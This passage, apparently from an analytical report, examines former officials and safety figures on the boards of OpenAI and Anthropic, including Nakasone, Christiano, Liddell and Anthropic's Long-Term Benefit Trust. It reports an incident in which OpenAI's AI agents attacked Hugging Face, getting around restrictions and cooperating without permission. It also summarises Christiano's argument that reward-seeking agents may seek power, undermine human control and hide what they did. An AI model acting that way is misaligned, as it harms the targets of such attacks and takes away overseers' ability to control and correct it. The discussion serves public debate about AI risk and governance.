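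Roytburg quotes no evidence from Snowden that Nakasone has helped the NSA get data from OpenAI, or that anyone appointed him to do so. The NSA would hardly need his help, because the government can already compel American companies to hand over users' data through the courts and under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). But a friendly director could matter if OpenAI had to decide whether to fight a broad demand in court. The most useful evidence would be a list of such demands and OpenAI's responses, most of which is likely to be secret.

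Nakasone spoke about surveillance in March 2026, soon after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified Pentagon systems. He said that to address fears of mass surveillance, the government's powers had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and the relevant executive orders. He also wanted lawmakers to think harder about how to monitor the military's use of AI. According to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk*, he said Americans tend to see government surveillance as bad and that intelligence agencies need the public's trust that they follow "the letter of the law".

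This would not satisfy Snowden. The government had defended the programs he exposed as lawful, and he objected largely to how much the law, as officials read it, let them collect. AI makes that disagreement more important, because a model can read millions of messages that an agency may lawfully hold but could never have paid people to read.

### Nakasone on Anthropic, China and cyber threats

At the same event, an Aspen Institute conference in California, Nakasone defended Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work. "This is not a supply chain risk," Nakasone said. He thought the country needed Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of large language models to work with the government, and he warned that the decision could undo decades of effort to build trust between the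 Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

OpenAI stood to gain customers from Anthropic's exclusion, so a director who cared only about its sales would have kept quiet. But OpenAI also had reason to oppose the precedent, because a government that can blacklist one AI company over a disagreement can do the same to another. Nakasone's remarks are consistent with either a retired general's concern for the national interest or a director's concern for OpenAI's long-term interests. They count against the idea that he is on the board to please whoever runs the Pentagon.

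Nakasone's other public warnings are about foreign adversaries. In February 2025 he told DistrictCon, a security conference in Washington, that the United States was falling further behind them in cyberspace. He sees AI as part of that contest, so he wants companies and the government to be on good terms.

Nakasone does not seem to have addressed loss of control in public. The dangers he discusses come from people, such as spies who steal a model, criminals who attack a hospital, or officials who exceed their powers. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't quite match that description, because the intruders were OpenAI's own AI agents. Still, much of what a security expert knows about limiting an intruder's access and noticing unusual activity would have helped there.

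### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is a borderline case among the officials because he made his name as an alignment researcher. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, and was still advising it when OpenAI appointed him in September 2026.

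The committee belongs to the nonprofit, where he has a vote, so his lack of a vote at the for-profit limits him less than it may seem. He joined six days after Astra's release began, so he had no say in it. He had been a member for less than three weeks when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

In its notice, the OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In the statement he published on joining, he said he considered them inadequate.

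### His argument about loss of control

Christiano's argument begins with the claim that AI may soon do AI research by itself. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.

Once that happens, progress could accelerate. Today a better training method improves a company's model but doesn't add researchers. If models do the research, a better method also gives the company more and better researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. This loop could stop because each new idea may be harder to find than the last, and because experiments need computing power, which doesn't grow just because there are more researchers. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months could bring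 more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

Christiano next considers what goals such systems would have. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent when its work scores well, so it gradually gets better at earning rewards. They hope the agent learns to do the task, but it may learn to pursue the reward itself, or something that accompanied reward in training. People who can correct it or switch it off are then an obstacle. Researchers have long thought that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they did. Christiano says recent incidents suggest that the problem is no longer only theoretical.

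An intelligence explosion would make this problem harder and leave less time to solve it. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

The first half of the argument is more speculative, since nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research, and a shortage of computing power might slow it to a pace people could manage. The evidence for the second half is better but incomplete. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around restrictions and cooperated without permission, much as he describes, but that doesn't establish that they had any lasting aim beyond the tests they were working on. His argument may not depend on such an aim, because a far more capable agent could do great damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

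In a footnote, Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that these were subjective estimates, meant to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and did not come from a model. They imply that if no such loss occurs in the first year, the risk over the following two is about 11%, or nearly 6% a year, so he did not expect the danger to pass quickly.

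By November he had raised the one-year figure to about 10%. In an interview that month, in which he spoke as a private citizen, he gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Both figures are higher than his overall estimate because they assume that developers do not slow down, while the overall estimate allows for the chance that they will.

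Christiano also became more specific about what AI companies should do. In September he had written that developers could slow down "as necessary", share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. In November he wanted them to pause their work on better algorithms, and Constantin quoted him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He told Patel the pause should last until the companies can secure their weights and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

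If Christiano is right, OpenAI must protect its weights from thieves to be able to pause, which makes Nakasone's speciality more relevant to loss of control than his own statements suggest. But it isn't clear that the committee could order the pause Christiano wants, since the public doesn't know whether its approval right covers research inside the company.

### His recusal at CAISI

Christiano, OpenAI's new director, was also advising CAISI, the government body that tests OpenAI's models. The Foundation addressed this in one sentence at the end of its notice, which said he would recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

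The first part stops Christiano from helping the government judge a company whose safety he oversees. Some of this was probably compulsory, because federal law bars government employees from working on particular matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The second part also keeps him out of evaluations of models from OpenAI's competitors. If he helped to test an unreleased Anthropic model, he would learn a competitor's secrets, and a harsh verdict from him could benefit OpenAI.

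Some conflicts remain. CAISI also works on standards and ways to reduce risk, and advice on these can help or hurt OpenAI even when it isn't about OpenAI or the evaluation of any model. Christiano also knows how the government tests models, which is useful knowledge for a company preparing for those tests. His colleagues at CAISI may find it awkward to criticise a company whose safety committee includes one of their advisers. With Driscoll, the worry was about what an official might do for a future employer, whereas Christiano holds both positions at once.

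Most of the drawbacks of this arrangement fall on the government. Christiano can no longer do the evaluations he used to work on at CAISI, some of which covered capabilities that matter for national security. CAISI can still ask him about alignment in general, but it can no longer use one of the field's best-known researchers for its main task, at a time when he thinks the next year could bring disaster. OpenAI gets his judgement on its models before release. If that judgement is unfavourable, the committee's confidentiality may prevent him from telling his colleagues in government.

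## Chris Liddell on Anthropic's board and the former officials on its trust

Before Christiano joined OpenAI's board, he helped oversee Anthropic. He was one of the five founding trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and left in April 2024 for his government post, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Most of the former officials at Anthropic have served on this trust, and only Chris Liddell sits on the company's board.

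### How Anthropic elects its directors

The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which earns them no money but lets them elect and remove some directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would start with one of five board seats and gain two more as time passed or the company raised more money.

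Anthropic gave its reasons the same year in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors tend to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic thought this would work badly for AI, which could do great harm to people who were neither the company's customers nor its stockholders. It wanted most of its directors to answer to people with no stake in its profits. The trust could, for example, make sure managers had reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business.

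The board now has seven seats. In the October post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong writer using the name loops (2026) used the company's charter to work out who fills them. Common stockholders elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elects the other four.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which changed who controls the stockholders' board seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Public stockholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share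 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders and the trust can therefore together choose the whole board.

### Who elected Liddell

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment on 13 February 2026, it said that stockholders and the trust elect the board, but it didn't say which of them had elected him. By contrast, it had said that the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, in 2025.

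The best evidence that the trust appointed Liddell came that spring, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the seventh director. Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority, which means at least four of the seven. It has named Narasimhan, Hastings and Jay Kreps, a software executive, as trust appointees. The fourth must be Liddell, unless the trust also appointed Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

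By process of elimination, loops concludes that it was Liddell. The timing also fits, because he would have given the trust three of the six directors, and Narasimhan would then have given it a majority. The inference is strong but not certain.

The trust's directors lost their majority in May, when Kreps resigned and left three directors on each side. His seat was still empty in early October. The chief executive breaks ties, so for more than four months Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the trust's directors had disagreed with the others. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

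### Why Anthropic chose him

Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. In Trump's first term he directed the American Technology Council, which worked on modernising the government's technology. He then became deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, helping to oversee technology, economic and regulatory initiatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He has also worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them.

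Daniela Amodei said Liddell had a record of helping organisations get technology, public service and governance right "when the stakes are highest". Her statement is a very general version of the expertise explanation and would fit almost any successful executive who had also worked in government.

Press coverage pointed to two more specific reasons for the appointment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described Liddell as a seasoned finance executive who had played a key role in taking General Motors public, which suggests that Anthropic was preparing for its own listing. The Washington Examiner's headline emphasized his time with Trump. Anthropic had good reason to want an ally in Trump's circle, because in October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had publicly accused the company of using fear to get regulation that suited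 it.

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, four months after Liddell joined, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The filing fits the listing explanation. A company about to publish its accounts needs directors who can find the problems in them first, and Liddell has extensive experience of that as a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.

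### The dispute with the government

Liddell's appointment did not protect Anthropic from the administration, if the company had also hoped for that. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, two weeks after Liddell's appointment, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally made the designation in early March, and Nakasone criticised it that month.

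The Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. The company's relationship with the government was still "deeply strained" in August, according to Constantin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (2026).

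By the autumn the two sides were at least appearing together. Dario Amodei joined Trump and other executives outside the West Wing on 29 September, the day of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

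Liddell's appointment did not prevent either of the government's two harshest actions against Anthropic. The accord isn't good evidence that he helped later, because it also covered competitors that did not have him on their boards. He may have helped in private, and the models might have stayed offline for longer than 19 days without him, but nobody outside can check.

The sequence also doesn't settle what Anthropic wanted in February, since the company could have sought goodwill and failed to win it. Its later decision to keep its two restrictions on military use is more informative, because dropping them would probably have earned more goodwill than appointing any director. Liddell may also have been a weaker link to Trump than his old title suggests. He had coordinated the White House's handover to Joe Biden's team after the 2020 election, which Trump claimed to have won.

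### Liddell's views and his safety role

When he joined the board, Liddell said his career had taught him that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". He called Anthropic's approach of building capable and responsible AI critical for the future. He didn't mention any particular danger, so his statement doesn't show whether he worries more about criminals using AI, mass unemployment or loss of control.

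Liddell's views on this are more important than most directors' would be. He and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where companies must convince a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. Liddell knows how large companies monitor financial risk, and he helped run the White House.

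Neither Liddell nor Narasimhan is an AI researcher, however, so they will probably need Anthropic's own staff to tell them what its evaluations missed. Kolter and Christiano, on OpenAI's committee, can read an evaluation and ask why the staff didn't run a different one. Liddell and Narasimhan are in a position similar to Hurd's, although a committee devoted to safety can ask for more than one director could. If the trust did elect Liddell, both he and Narasimhan owe their seats to people outside the company, which should make it easier for them to tell the founders no.

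### The former officials on the trust

Jason Matheny, one of the founding trustees Anthropic announced in 2023, was the first former official on the trust. He had directed IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House before he headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Anthropic's board chose the founding trustees after a year-long search for people who understood AI's risks and how it was likely to develop.

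In March 2023, Matheny told a Senate committee that the country was unprepared for AI that could help people design biological weapons and new cyber weapons. He left the trust that December, after a few months, to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. When Christiano left four months later, the trust had lost the two founding trustees who had worked most directly on the dangers of AI.

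Richard Fontaine joined the trust in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had worked at the State Department, at the National Security Council and for Senator John McCain. He also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, said Fontaine would help guide Anthropic as AI affected global security. Dario Amodei connected the appointment to his belief that democracies must stay ahead in AI.

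In his statement, published by Anthropic, Fontaine described transformative AI as "on the near-term horizon" and said companies must consider what it would do to security, jobs and human relationships. He also said that conversations with the Amodeis and the trustees had convinced him that Anthropic took these questions seriously. Like Liddell, he did not say how likely he thought a disaster was.

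Two months after Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic created a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and a former acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan. The council advises Anthropic on government uses of AI, but its members, like Driscoll at OpenAI, have no say in how the company is governed.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, became a trustee on 9 July 2026. He led the Fed through the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel prize for his research on banks and financial crises. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help Anthropic anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, and he will contribute to the company's economic research. In Anthropic's announcement, Bernanke said AI's potential is enormous, "and so is the range of outcomes", and that the result would depend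 partly on the institutions people build around it.

### Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar served on the trust for about six months. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 21 January, when he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had been a California Supreme Court justice and served in three presidential administrations. Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's growing role in competition between countries.

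Cuéllar had done more work on AI policy than most of the other officials. He and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li helped lead a California working group on frontier AI models. In its 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. When he joined the trust, Cuéllar said the need for governance that combined private dynamism with civic responsibility had "never been more urgent".

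In August 2026 he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn confirms that he went directly from the trust to the new job, and Anthropic still listed him as a trustee when Bernanke joined in July. His new job includes managing relations with the US government, and he reports to Daniela Amodei.

A trustee is supposed to be independent of Anthropic's managers, and the trust can replace most of the directors who supervise them. Cuéllar now works for one of those managers. Trustees who know the company may offer them a senior job have a reason not to annoy its managers. The trust pays trustees only for their time and bars them from holding a financial stake in Anthropic, but an executive job can be worth far more than a trustee's fee.

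In January Cuéllar intended to go to Stanford University in the summer to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, so he probably changed his mind while he was a trustee. It isn't public when his talks with Anthropic began or whether he stayed out of the trust's decisions during them. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for the company would remove most of the problem.

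Cuéllar's appointment is also some of the clearest evidence for the access explanation at Anthropic. The company explicitly gave a former official the task of dealing with governments during a dispute with one. The appointment makes less sense as an attempt to please Trump, since a Democratic governor had put Cuéllar on the court.

### How much power the trust has

In October Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the government on defence, joined Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke on the trust, leaving one of its five seats empty. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but since Christiano left, the trust has had no member who made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's board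 appointments support his view, since it chose Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell, who are all experienced executives.

Other critics doubt that the trust could win a serious dispute with the company. Morley and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, which they called a failsafe to protect stockholders. The trustees must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before choosing new trustees, and the company may refuse some of their requests for information, for example to protect customers' secrets.

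In early October, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. After reading the registration statement later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

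Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about its governance. Its closest answer is still its 2023 account, in which it called the trust an experiment. It wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an untested design, expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement, and set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power. These are sensible reasons to allow changes without the trustees' agreement in the first years. They became weaker once the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, because Anthropic itself had argued that checks matter more as its technology becomes more powerful.

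Whether the escape route is dangerous depends on whom the trust is meant to restrain. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors who want faster releases can't remove the trust's powers by themselves, so the trust protects the founders' mission from the stock market quite well. It protects the public from the founders much less well, because the founders and employees could overrule the trustees with a vote. They wouldn't have to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 to force its board to take Altman back.
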